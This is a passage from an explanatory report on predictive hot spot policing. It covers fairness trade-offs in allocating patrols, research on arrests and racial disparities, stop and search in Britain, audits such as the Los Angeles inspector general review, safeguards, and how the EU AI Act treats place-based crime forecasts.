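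Suppose a city has two districts with 10,000 residents each. Northside, which is mostly Black, has 60 shootings a year, and Southside, which is mostly white, has 20. The police have 40 patrols to divide between the districts. Officers make ten stops per patrol and find something in one stop in ten, which is about the London rate for weapons. Suppose also that each patrol prevents 1 percent of the shootings in its district. In each column below, the figure for Northside comes first.

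| | Patrols | Fruitless stops | Shootings prevented | Shootings that still happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 20 and 20 | 180 and 180 | 12 and 4 | 48 and 16 |
| Proportionality to crime | 30 and 10 | 270 and 90 | 18 and 2 | 42 and 18 |
| Every patrol in Northside | 40 and 0 | 360 and 0 | 24 and 0 | 36 and 20 |

Moving from parity to proportionality prevents four more shootings in total, with six fewer in Northside and two more in Southside. It also subjects Northside residents to 90 more fruitless stops, or 15 for each additional shooting prevented there. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a good trade, and calculation can't settle the question. Northside residents have the best claim to be consulted.

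No allocation of patrols can protect this city's residents equally. Even if every patrol went to Northside, its residents would face nearly twice the risk that Southside residents do, and they would be subject to all 360 fruitless stops.

The result also depends on how a department measures fruitless stops. If it uses the share of stops that find nothing, that share is 90 percent in both districts, however it divides the patrols. It could then report equal treatment while its officers stopped three times as many innocent people in Northside.

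Patrols can stay proportional while both districts have the same number of fruitless stops, if officers in Northside make fewer stops per patrol. If they made a third as many, their 30 patrols would make 100 stops, as many as Southside's 10 patrols, and each district would have 90 fruitless stops. Whether the patrols would still prevent 20 shootings depends on how much of the deterrence comes from searches rather than from officers' presence. The Pittsburgh results suggest that patrols can reduce violence with very few arrests, but the trial did not test searches separately.

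### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

A better forecast would not remove the conflict. Even a model that makes no errors fails demographic parity if the groups have different base rates, as Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*. A model that correctly predicted all 80 shootings would flag Northside three times as often as Southside.

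They also describe two standards for a model's errors. Calibration means that predicted probabilities are equally reliable for every group, so a predicted risk of 10 percent matches an actual rate of 10 percent in each. Equalised odds means that the hit rate and the false alarm rate are the same for every group. A model can be calibrated but fail equalised odds even when its data are unbiased.

Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 1,000 cells. A forecast for the year gives 600 cells in Northside and 200 in Southside a 10 percent chance of a shooting, and the rest no chance. The forecast proves calibrated, with 60 shootings in Northside and 20 in Southside, each in a different cell. If police patrol every cell with a 10 percent risk, they cover every shooting in both districts. But they also patrol 540 of the 940 Northside cells without a shooting, or 57 percent, compared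 with 180 of 980 in Southside, or 18 percent. To equalise those rates, they would have to stop patrolling some of the risky cells in Northside or start patrolling safe ones in Southside.

Wu and his co-authors propose minimising a weighted total of errors while keeping the groups' rates of missed cases within a few points of each other, rather than exactly equal. Applied to patrols, this would prevent a forecast from missing a much larger share of crimes in one district than in another, but it would not limit the false alarms in either. To set the weights, someone would have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed shooting.

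### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The best-known test of whether forecasts change who gets arrested comes from PredPol's founders and a colleague. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the race of the people arrested on the algorithm's days and the analysts' days of the Los Angeles trial. As shares of all Black, Latino and white people arrested, the results were:

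| Division | Black, analyst days | Black, algorithm days | Latino, analyst days | Latino, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 12% | 11% | 69% | 69% |
| North Hollywood | 15% | 15% | 57% | 57% |
| Southwest | 66% | 67% | 30% | 30% |

The differences are no larger than chance would produce, and the total number of arrests also changed little. But the forecast patrol boxes accounted for only about 3 percent of arrests on analyst days and 6 percent on algorithm days, so even a large change inside them would barely have changed the division's total.

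After an adjustment for the unequal number of days in North Hollywood, arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days. Arrests of Black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests in the boxes was 70 percent on analyst days and 76 percent on algorithm days. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few arrests, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

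Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per recorded crime in the boxes were about the same under both methods in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in Foothill. This explanation is reasonable, but police still arrested more people in the places the algorithm selected.

The comparison also cannot show that either method is fair, since the analysts' choices may have been biased too. Judging whether 67 percent is too high in Southwest would require an independent measure of who committed the offences, which the trial lacked. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis cannot determine whether the arrests were biased.

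The researchers also had no data on stops and searches. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public in an average year, and only 1.6 percent of them are arrests. The researchers think it unlikely that stops increased without affecting the number of arrests, but an increase in stops in which officers found nothing would not appear in arrest data.

### Less crime and a wider racial gap

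Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used a more direct comparison. An unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents was using PredPol. In November 2019 it added burglaries of homes and businesses to the crimes in its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes that officers received. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare those boxes when officers had them on their maps and when they did not.

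Serious property and violent crime was about 30 percent lower when the boxes were on the maps, a reduction of about 2.9 crimes for every 1,000 boxes per shift. The true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to nearly six crimes. There was no sign that the crime had moved to adjoining boxes.

Arrests for serious violence fell among white people but not among Black people. The difference was statistically significant when Jabri included the adjoining boxes. There was also weaker evidence that police arrested Black people more often in traffic incidents. Jabri cites a similar 2020 finding by Chalfin and colleagues that larger police forces reduced serious crime but also recorded more minor offences, such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, particularly among Black people.

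The gap in arrests for violence widened because arrests of white people fell, so the wider gap is not clear evidence that patrols led officers to arrest more Black people. The patrols may have deterred white offenders more, or officers may have treated suspects differently. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went. The traffic arrests are easier to interpret because officers have so much choice about whom to pull over. A department could keep the patrols and tell officers not to use them for minor traffic stops.

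### Building parity into the forecast

The adjustment that PredPol's founders devised, but the company did not adopt, changes the model itself so that it spreads patrols more evenly. Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, tested it with a self-exciting model of crime in Indianapolis. Software normally fits such a model by finding the parameters that make the recorded crimes as likely as possible. The researchers subtracted a penalty:

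score = fit to recorded crimes − χ × unfairness

They calculated unfairness by taking the difference in patrols per resident between each pair of racial groups, squaring it and adding up the results. If one group receives three patrols per 1,000 residents and another receives one, the pair adds 4 to the total. If the gap narrows to one patrol, the pair adds 1. The number χ (chi) sets the trade-off between accuracy and smaller gaps, and when it is zero there is no penalty for unfairness. The model also needs data on how many people of each race live in an area.

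The researchers fitted the model to crimes from 2012 and tested it on 2013, choosing 50 cells a day for each of four offences. The penalty brought patrols per resident close to equality, although Black and Hispanic residents still received 20 to 35 percent more for aggravated assault and burglary. But the prediction accuracy index was 30 to 250 percent higher without the penalty, depending on the offence, which means that the fairer list contained 23 to 71 percent less crime in the same total area. The fairer list still contained at least six times as much crime as the same number of cells chosen at random.

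If the records exaggerate crime in minority neighbourhoods, some of that lost accuracy was only in predicting the records, not crime itself. If residents there really are victims more often, the penalty takes patrols away from them, a danger that Mohler and colleagues point out. The second possibility seems more likely for robbery and aggravated assault, because police mostly learn about these crimes from the public.

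The penalty also counts everyone who lives in a patrolled cell, whether or not an officer stops them. *Allocating police resources while limiting racial inequality* (Wheeler, 2018) focuses on the stops instead. In New York, about 90 percent of the people police stopped belonged to minorities. In all but one of the 20 cells with the most violent crime, the share was above 95 percent. Wheeler's method chooses the most violent cells it can while keeping the expected minority share of stops below a set limit.

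A department can sometimes lower the minority share of stops while giving up little predicted crime. It might replace a cell with 30 predicted crimes, where 90 percent of stops would involve minorities, with one that has 28 and a share of 50 percent. But across New York, reducing the share to 80 percent, still above the roughly 70 percent minority share of the city's population, left the chosen cells with only about 55 percent as much crime as the unrestricted list. Wheeler therefore thinks the best a department can realistically promise is that its forecasts will not make the existing disparity worse. Better data would not help, because the most violent places would still be in minority neighbourhoods even if gunshot sensors replaced crime reports.

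Both methods change where patrols go but treat what officers do there as fixed, which makes fairness appear to require a bigger trade-off than it has to. In Northside, cutting the number of stops per patrol reduced the burden without moving any officers away from the shootings.

### Stop and search in British hot spots

The British government wants more targeted searches in hot spots. In its knife crime plan of April 2026, the Home Office says it will encourage forces to "embed Stop and Search within hotspot policing responses" where knife crime is high. The same plan reports that police in England and Wales were 3.8 times as likely to search Black people as white people in the year to March 2025. The figure had been 3.7 a year earlier. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, told parliament in May 2026 that the disparity "remains unacceptable", according to the Home Office's *Stop and Search*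 (2026). *Turning a spotlight on stop and search*, by the campaign group StopWatch, also reports that 67 percent of searches in 2024/25 ended in no further action.

Black people are also more likely to be stabbed. Hospitals admit them for assaults with a sharp object at more than four times the rate for white people. They made up 22 percent of those killed with a knife in the year to March 2025, but are about 4 percent of the population. These figures are a strong argument for protecting Black residents but a weaker one for the disparity in searches, because only 13 percent of the London searches were for weapons. Police found a weapon in about one in 70 of the other searches, which were for things such as drugs and stolen property.

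The ratio can be misleading. Dorset Police's *Q4 Stop and Search Performance Report 2025/26* gives a ratio of 13 to 1, but this is based on about 27 searches of Black people in three months. The force warns that the ratio is calculated from the resident population and so doesn't account for people stopped away from home. This probably also inflates the figure in The Guardian's *Black people up to 48 times more likely to be stopped* (2026), which comes from some of the best-off parts of London. Still, if the disparity is large even there, violent hot spots cannot be its only cause.

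The Home Office promises to monitor the number of searches in the areas with the most concentrated knife crime. It will also work with forces to compare where officers search, and the reasons they give, with what they find. The plan also includes better data on ethnicity, body-worn cameras and panels of residents who review searches. Its section on stop and search sets no limit on searches that find nothing and no target for reducing the 3.8 ratio.

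Checking officers' reasons may be the most useful of these measures. The London Assembly's *Disproportionality of Stop and Search* (2026) cites research by the mayor's policing office, which found that officers gave vaguer grounds for searching Black Londoners than white ones. In many cases the grounds included being in a "high crime area". If officers can cite the location as a reason, marking a street as a hot spot makes it easier to justify searching anyone there.

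The Home Office leaves knife possession out of its main measure of progress because the number of recorded offences depends on how many people police search. A force that added those offences to its hot spot map would create the feedback loop that the Home Office has avoided in its measure.

### Too many searches and too little protection

A fruitless search can harm the person searched as well as take up their time. The Home Office plan cites a national survey in which half of 101 children who had experienced a search said they trusted the police less, felt humiliated and found it traumatic. The sample is small, but individual accounts are similar. Blackburn (2026), in *Merseyside Police stop and search more children than anywhere else*, describes Tino, whom two plain-clothes officers stopped near his home in Toxteth when he was 14. He had run across the road at a green man, not knowing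 they were police, and they accused him of running from them. He said being searched "makes you feel like a criminal".

Neither source shows that a forecast led to the searches. But if forecasts lead to more searches, the loss of trust could also reduce crime reporting, as police violence did in Milwaukee.

The plan cites a London survey of 11,874 children and young people, in which 53 percent thought stop and search would help prevent people from carrying knives and 14 percent disagreed. Support was lower among Black and mixed-ethnicity children, who were also less likely to think police carried out searches fairly, but in every ethnic group more children wanted some stop and search than wanted none.

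Residents can also suffer from too little policing. Mohler, Raje and their co-authors note that officers in poor Black and Hispanic areas may spend their shifts going from call to call, so residents wait too long for help and lose faith in the police. The same neighbourhood can suffer from both too much policing and too little. Semsar and colleagues recount that the protests in Baltimore after Freddie Gray died in 2015 from injuries suffered in police custody were about heavy surveillance, wrongful arrests and slow responses to calls for help.

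Police in Baltimore then pulled back for about a month. Arrests fell, and homicides and shootings rose. The withdrawal may have led to more deaths, but looters had also taken large amounts of narcotics from about 30 pharmacies and drug clinics, which some people believe contributed to the rise in crime. The two possible causes cannot be separated in this episode.

A department would learn more about both complaints by publishing, for each neighbourhood, how long people wait after an emergency call and how many stops per resident find nothing. A count of patrols would not reveal either one.

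Some British projects already use hot spots for more than patrols and searches. In Brixton, south London, the knife crime map highlighted two hexagons where phone robberies were a major cause of the violence. The police, the council and local businesses responded with youth workers, a mobile support unit, more neighbourhood policing and changes to places where people hid weapons. The Home Office's *‘No Place for Knives’ campaign launches in London hotspots* (2026) describes advertising in Westminster and Croydon meant to deter people from carrying knives. It is too early to know whether either project will reduce stabbings, but ineffective advertising is much less of a burden on residents than searches that find nothing.

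## Audits and technical safeguards

An auditor can check a forecasting system for most of the faults described so far, but the findings depend on which records the auditor can get. Journalists and campaigners usually have to work from leaked or published files. An official inspector can demand patrol logs, but these help only if they are accurate, and many of the logs in Los Angeles were wrong.

### Four kinds of audit

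| Subject of the audit | Records the auditor needs | What the auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Crime records showing how police learned of each incident, and an independent count such as a victim survey | Which places or offences are over- or under-recorded | How the model handles the errors |
| Predictions | Past forecasts, later crime records and census figures | Who lives in the flagged areas, and how often a crime followed | Whether officers went there |
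| Officers' use | Patrol logs, vehicle locations and dispatch records | Whether patrols followed the forecast, and for how long | Whether the patrols prevented anything |
| Effects on residents | Crimes, stops, searches and arrests, in patrolled areas and in similar areas without the patrols | Whether violence fell and whether searches rose | Which part of the system was responsible |

Lum and Isaac's Oakland study began as an audit of training data, and The Markup's analysis of leaked PredPol files audited predictions. Jabri studied effects but had no data on where officers went. None of the four audits strictly requires the vendor's source code, which companies are reluctant to hand over. The code would help explain why a model flags a street, but anyone with a year of forecasts and crime reports can measure how often the forecasts were correct.

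A system can pass three of these audits and still do harm. Imagine a city that forecasts robbery almost entirely from victims' reports. The flagged cells contain a large share of later robberies, and officers patrol those cells as directed. But searches there rise from 50 to 150 a month while robberies stay at 12. Only the audit of effects would detect this, and it needs the most data.

### The Los Angeles review

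In August 2018 the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the city's police, told its inspector general to examine the department's data-driven programmes. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) is mainly an audit of how officers used the programmes. It covers two place-based programmes, PredPol and Operation LASER. By then, PredPol forecast only car theft and theft from cars. LASER dealt with violent and gun crime, and used both patrol zones and a separate list of "chronic offenders". Analysts, not software, chose the zones, so this part of LASER was ordinary hot spots policing.

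The inspector general wanted to know how much time officers spent in the selected places, what they did there and whether crime fell. GPS trackers in police cars logged 138,498 hours in the LASER zones in 2018, but 51 percent of that time came from cars marked "not in service", which usually meant they were parked and empty. The department counted these cars because, it argued, even a parked police car may deter crime. Three divisions had drawn a zone around a police building, so cars parked there counted as patrols. Those cars may have accounted for up to a third of all the recorded time.

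The remaining hours averaged 4.6 a day in each zone, and officers spent much of that time answering calls. Activity that officers started themselves, such as stops and extra patrols, took up about half an hour a day.

Recorded violence fell by 5 percent in the zones between 2017 and 2018, and by 4 percent outside them. More patrol time did not reliably coincide with less crime. In the last quarter of 2018, officers spent 17 percent less time in the zones than a year earlier, yet violence there was 9 percent lower. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven divisions and no better in six, about what chance would produce. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures because many other things affect crime.

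The PredPol records were worse, because the department's two systems for measuring time in the boxes contradicted each other. For one, officers entered a code when they arrived and another when they left. The other tracked their cars automatically. In the Devonshire division, the first system recorded 3,877 hours for the year and the second 901. In Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. The inspector general therefore gave up on comparing patrol time with crime by division.

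In January 2019, the car trackers logged 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, and 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute. Most were probably officers driving through on their way elsewhere. One box had 458 visits because it contained a police building. The trackers also recorded five visits of more than ten hours, but according to their own logs, the officers were in the surrounding area answering calls.

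The inspector general inferred from the short visits that PredPol had little effect on residents. That is plausible for most boxes, since a one-minute drive through a street burdens nobody. But the inference relies on the same trackers that recorded the ten-hour visits, and the records did not link visits to stops or arrests. The few long visits matter much more, and the review could not establish what officers did during them or whether they were there because of the forecast.

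The review recommended written rules for choosing zones, boundaries that exclude police buildings, and a single reliable measure of patrol time. It also called for regular public reports, independent evaluations, and a chance for residents to comment before the department adopted a new programme.

The department ended LASER the following month instead. Its chief spokesman, Josh Rubenstein, said the data were "inconsistent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). Police had already stopped issuing the offender lists in August 2018, but the public did not learn of this until March 2019. Police chief Michel Moore still maintained that the programmes had helped bring about the lowest crime rates in years, but the inspector general's figures were not enough to confirm or refute this claim.

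The LAPD stopped using PredPol in April 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, Moore attributed the decision to the pandemic's financial crisis. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the group's years of campaigning against the software. The financial explanation is a little odd, because the inspector general had found in 2019 that the department was getting the software free, apart from indirect costs such as its own dashboard, though a new contract might have changed that. The department had used PredPol since 2011 without ever establishing whether it worked.

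### One finding, several remedies

A clear finding of bias does not settle what a city should do. Rotaru and colleagues' study of Chicago found that when crime rose, arrests per crime went up in wealthy neighbourhoods and down elsewhere. For *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, Marta Ziosi and Dasha Pruss interviewed 18 people from community organisations, universities and public bodies about the Chicago model. The groups disagreed about what the bias consisted of, and each used the evidence to argue for changes that suited its own position and political aims. Community groups argued for what a later summary calls "liberation and healing", while public officials used the evidence to defend existing institutions.

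Someone who thinks poor neighbourhoods get too little protection can cite the arrest figures in favour of more officers there, while someone who thinks the police mainly serve the wealthy can cite the same figures in favour of moving money from the police to other services. The choice between these policies depends on what one expects policing to achieve, which the study of arrests did not measure. Ziosi and Pruss want the experience of communities affected by imprisonment to guide how people use such evidence, so that it can challenge the status quo.

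Eighteen interviews can show that these uses exist but not how common they are. Still, they are a good reason for a city to decide before an audit how it will act on the result. Officials who have already agreed to withdraw a forecast that performs no better than last year's map will find it harder to use a poor result to justify buying a better forecast.

### A British workshop on acceptable uses

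Police and residents can have this argument in a more structured way if they meet before a force buys anything. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, published in August 2026, reports on a one-day workshop with 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics. About half of the participants belonged to ethnic minorities. They discussed 13 uses of AI in small mixed groups, focusing on racial bias. They rated each use green (minimal checks), amber (only in a specific context and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and wrote their reasons on worksheets.

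All three groups that rated hot spot mapping chose amber, while all four that rated predictions of whether a named person would reoffend chose red. Participants rejected the whole idea of those predictions but accepted that police need to plan where to send officers.

The groups did not want hot spot forecasts to rely mainly on arrests, and they agreed that making more arrests is not a worthy goal in itself. They worried about feedback loops, about crime moving elsewhere and about maps that had no connection to the social causes of violence. They liked the idea of sharing the maps with other agencies and drawing on wider sources of data. These points amount to looser conditions than the groups set for live facial recognition, which they wanted police to use only against serious crime.

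The ratings need careful reading because the information sheet for participants said that hot spot software usually uses arrest data, which is not true of PredPol or ResourceRouter. A model trained on victims' reports would address the main objection about data. The sheet also grouped crime maps with software that recommends stops and searches, so the amber rating covers two very different tools.

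The organisers recruited mostly through a police programme on race, and they acknowledge that people who refuse to work with the police were missing. They say a force or vendor would be misusing the paper by citing it as evidence of community support. The paper's more useful finding is that the groups, though asked about racial bias, kept returning to whether a tool works and who would benefit, which a technical audit of bias can easily skip.

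### Recording where officers went

Most other safeguards depend on logging. Without it, nobody can tell whether a forecast failed because it was wrong or because no one followed it. Judging by the Los Angeles records, a useful log would show when officers arrived and left, whether the forecast or a call had brought them, and whether they stopped, searched or arrested anyone. Logs should exclude empty cars and police stations.

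Automatic trackers save officers time and are harder to forget than manual codes, but a tracker in a car cannot record where officers go on foot or why they visited an area. If officers have to enter a reason, some will forget and others will choose whichever code makes them look busy. A supervisor can compare a sample of the tracker data with officers' activity logs, which is how the inspector general found the ten-hour visits.

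Los Angeles already had this safeguard, because it kept patrol logs throughout the period under review, but nobody seems to have checked until 2019 whether the logs made sense.

### Leaving out records and reweighting them

A department can weaken the feedback loop by training its model only on incidents that the public reported. For most violence, this removes little data, since officers discover few of these crimes themselves. Each record needs a field showing how police learned of the incident. A strict rule could also remove some of the most reliable records, such as that of a shooting where an officer finds the wounded person before anyone calls. It would be better to keep such a record whenever a hospital or a witness confirms it.

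Leaving out drug offences addresses a different problem, which is that police look for drugs far more in some places than in others. The department can then no longer forecast drug crime, but it loses little if the records mostly show where officers have been searching. Vendors' policies already put this safeguard partly in force. But some of PredPol's customers forecast drug crime against the company's advice, so such advice is a weak safeguard unless the software enforces it. Neither exclusion helps in places where victims don't call the police.

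A department could give discovered incidents less weight where patrols are frequent, as in the correction that Ensign and colleagues devised for their urn model. This keeps more of the data than deleting those incidents, but it requires accurate patrol logs. If Los Angeles had weighted discovered incidents by the inverse of patrol hours, one incident in Harbor would have counted as much as 431 in Devonshire according to the manual codes, but only as much as 2.4 according to the car trackers. With records this inconsistent, the correction could do more harm than the feedback loop. So far, researchers have tested it only in simulations.

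### Sending some patrols at random

Both of these methods rely on what patrols find. A department could also send some patrols to cells chosen at random, to learn about places its forecast never flags. In the imaginary city of 4,400 cells and twenty daily patrols, two random patrols a day would make 730 visits a year. An average cell would get one visit about every six years, too few to estimate the rate in any single cell. Pooling the cells into ten districts would give 73 visits each, which might reveal large differences in open drug dealing but would reveal almost nothing about assaults, which officers rarely witness. The city would also give up roughly a tenth of whatever crime prevention its twenty forecast patrols provide.

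The department would sacrifice less protection by drawing lots only near the cutoff. It could always patrol the ten highest-ranked cells and choose ten of the next twenty by lot each day. Those twenty cells have similar scores, so the city would lose little protection. Each would also have a 50 percent chance of a patrol, which provides the known probability required for the weighting method.

The lottery also serves as a permanent trial. If each borderline cell has one recorded violent crime every twenty days, the ten cells not selected each day would together record about 220 in 15 months. By the rough calculation used for the Philadelphia trial, that is enough for a good chance of detecting a 25% reduction. If analysts count reported and discovered incidents separately, they can also see how many records the patrols add.

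The department learns nothing from the existing cutoff, which is nearly as arbitrary as a lottery. Residents may still dislike the idea of assigning police protection at random. Until now, random assignment has mostly been a research method. Los Angeles and Philadelphia used it in trials that lasted months, not in routine patrolling.

### Simulating a system before using it

A city can also test a forecast on its own past records before any officer acts on it. Semsar and colleagues recommend this because results from one city may not hold in another. In their Baltimore simulation, White neighbourhoods sometimes received too many patrols, the reverse of the pattern in Oakland. Baltimore's police had been using predictive tools without testing them this way.

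The simulation needs only public crime data and a computer, and the researchers have published their code, but its results depend on assumptions about things nobody has measured. Semsar and colleagues calculated a single city-wide reporting rate from national figures and Baltimore's mix of crimes, but reporting can vary widely between districts, as it did in Bogotá. A simulation that uses one rate for the whole city cannot detect the harm these differences cause.

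A department should vary the assumed reporting and detection rates by neighbourhood and check whether its conclusion still holds. If one method looks fairer only when every district reports crime equally, the department needs a victim survey before drawing a conclusion. It also needs the vendor's cooperation, because a commercial product may behave differently from a researcher's reconstruction. The Baltimore researchers built their version of PredPol from a simplified formula in a 2015 paper. City-specific simulation is still a proposal, and no police force is required to do it.

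### Public records, ethics committees and expiry dates

Residents can question a forecast only if they know it exists. Britain has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use and why they use them. It became mandatory for central government departments in December 2024, but not for police forces. Only two police records had appeared by 2025, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries*, whereas Amnesty found that at least 33 forces had used predictive tools. Readers also cannot judge whether a tool works unless its record includes the hit rate, the precision and a comparison with a simple map.

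An ethics committee can ask for such figures before a force goes ahead. West Midlands Police, which has developed a model for predicting knife crime, takes advice from one. A standing committee can follow a project from the first proposal, when changes are still easy to make. However, the police decide what to bring to it and whether to follow its recommendations, and its members may lack the time or skill to test a model.

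Independent testing would fill that gap, but it is largely voluntary. In its guidance on AI, the National Police Chiefs' Council tells British forces to check how a tool affects different racial groups. As the workshop's organisers point out, the guidance gives little detail on how to do this, and forces rarely carry out such evaluations or publish them. The Los Angeles inspector general also recommended independent evaluations of each programme, but the department abandoned both within about a year.

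An expiry date would make testing harder to postpone, because the forecast would switch off after a fixed period unless an outside body reviewed the evidence and renewed it. LASER had no expiry date. It started in one division in 2011 and had reached 16 of the city's 21 by the time of the review. It was due to expand to the other five in 2019, even though no one had recently updated the studies of whether it worked.

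The period has to be long enough to detect an effect. At the rate of violence in the Philadelphia trial, a test would need more than two years to detect a reduction of a quarter, so a one-year limit would mean deciding on the basis of random variation. A two-stage rule would avoid this. After six months, the department would have to show that its logs are reliable and that the forecast is more accurate than last year's crime map when both are tested on past data. After two or three years, it would have to show an effect on violence. None of the police forces discussed here appears to have adopted such a rule.

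### Responses other than patrols

A forecast of violence can lead to responses other than a patrol. In the Brixton case from the British knife crime plan, the police and local authorities first identified the streets and junctions where robbers took people's phones, and the places where offenders hid knives. Local businesses joined the response, which included redesigning some of those places and sending youth workers to people at high risk. It also included more neighbourhood officers and better CCTV, so it was not an alternative to policing. The Home Office gives no before-and-after figures for robberies or stabbings.

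Mapping is also being used to direct money to schools. A programme run by the Youth Endowment Fund, a government-backed research centre on youth violence, will support about 250 schools in areas where the map shows the most knife crime involving young people. Up to 50 of them will get intensive help, which could include trusted adults pupils can turn to and attention to where and when they feel unsafe.

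The fund estimates that mentoring reduces violence by 21 percent on average and that access to a youth club may reduce children's offending by 13 percent. These averages come from programmes in general, not from tests of sending help to areas identified by a crime map, but they suggest that doing so could be worth the cost. The Home Office puts the economic and social cost of 56 robberies in one Birmingham hexagon at £746,820, or about £13,300 each. A £100,000 youth project would therefore pay for itself if it prevented eight of them.

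Support can also be intrusive. In areas with a lot of knife crime, the government is piloting panels that look for children who have been suspects in several crimes but received no help. In their first three full months, the panels discussed more than 1,300 children and made over 700 referrals to services such as mentoring and sport. Many of those children may welcome the offer, but the panels start from a map of places and produce a list of named children, chosen partly on suspicion. The records used to compile that list need the same checks as the records used to direct patrols.

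## Legal limits and the case for a ban

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. A police force that ignores them breaks the law only if it also breaches a rule on equality, personal data, searches or AI. The European Union has the most detailed rules on AI, but the strictest of them cover forecasts about people and barely apply to maps of places.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is "based solely on" profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour or movements.

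According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the ban rests on the principle that the authorities should judge people by what they have done. The Act's preamble gives examples of characteristics that are not enough to mark someone as a likely offender, including nationality, level of debt, type of car and, importantly for crime maps, place of residence.

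The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the provision does not prohibit crime forecasting as such. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, car and marital status would be illegal. In another, police investigating two people who have discussed buying guns in online chat groups are allowed to use software that combines a crime forecast for the area with number-plate records of the suspects' cars.

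Place-based forecasting falls outside the ban because, in principle, it does not assess any specific individual. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses past crime rates and street maps to score parts of a city for the risk of burglary or knife crime, so that police can decide where to send more or fewer patrols. This description could fit most of the products in use.

In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a whole AI system as person-based if it scores a location and then uses that score in profiling a person. Suppose one program rates a street as high-risk for robbery, and a second adds points to the risk score of everyone who lives there. The second score is illegal if it is based only on such profiling.

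The article does not appear to apply if an officer sees the street highlighted on a map and decides to question a resident. The officer has also treated an address as a sign of guilt, but no AI system has assessed the resident. The resident would have to rely on the ordinary law on police stops.

### High-risk duties and their dates

A system that is not banned can still be high-risk, which brings duties including data quality, risk management and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has five entries for law enforcement. Three could seem to cover forecasting: assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim, assessing a person's risk of offending, and profiling people during investigations.

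All three entries concern people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) state that they do not cover "the analysis or mapping of locations or geographic areas". The AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* page, which gives examples for each entry, also excludes software that assigns "criminality scores" to neighbourhoods, provided it does not profile individuals. This exclusion probably matters more than the one from the ban, because a police force in the EU can buy a crime map without any duty under the high-risk rules to test its accuracy or check it for bias.

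Some inputs make the classification harder. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System used the distance to the homes of known suspects, which is personal data. The Commission's draft gives the example of a risk map for mass events that relies "solely on geographical and non-personal data", and the Dutch system would not have met that description. However, it scored squares on a map, not suspects. The Dutch police began phasing it out before anyone had to decide how to classify it.

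A patrol tool might also count as high-risk because Annex III includes systems that dispatch emergency services, including the police, or set priorities for dispatching them. Under the European Commission's draft, a forecast falls in this category only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send emergency responders. One example is a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends how to allocate staff. Software that assigns officers to a street corner for 15 minutes seems fairly similar.

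However, the draft describes emergency services as giving immediate help where there is a direct risk to life, health or property, and a preventive patrol usually goes where nobody has asked for help. The draft also exempts some systems that only prepare information for a commander to evaluate and confirm. This route would therefore probably not cover most patrol forecasts either, but it would cover a product that also ranked incoming emergency calls.

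| Police tool | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Predicts that a person will offend, solely from a profile | Banned since February 2025 |
| Feeds a location's score into such a profile | Treated as person-based, and banned on the same condition |
| Supports an assessment of a suspect that already rests on verifiable facts | High-risk |
| Ranks emergency calls or decides where to send responders | High-risk |
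| Maps where crime is likely, without profiling anyone | Neither banned nor high-risk |

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that summer, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives public authorities longer for older systems. A police force and its vendor have until 2 August 2030 to comply if the tool is in service before the 2027 start date and its design does not change significantly.

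Breaking one of the Act's prohibitions can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Member states decide how far these fines apply to public bodies, so a vendor may risk a larger fine than the police force that uses its software.

### The equality duty and the Bridges judgment

The AI Act does not bind police forces in Great Britain, which has no equivalent law. The most useful general rule is the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A force must examine a policy's likely effects on different groups before adopting it, and keep doing so afterwards.

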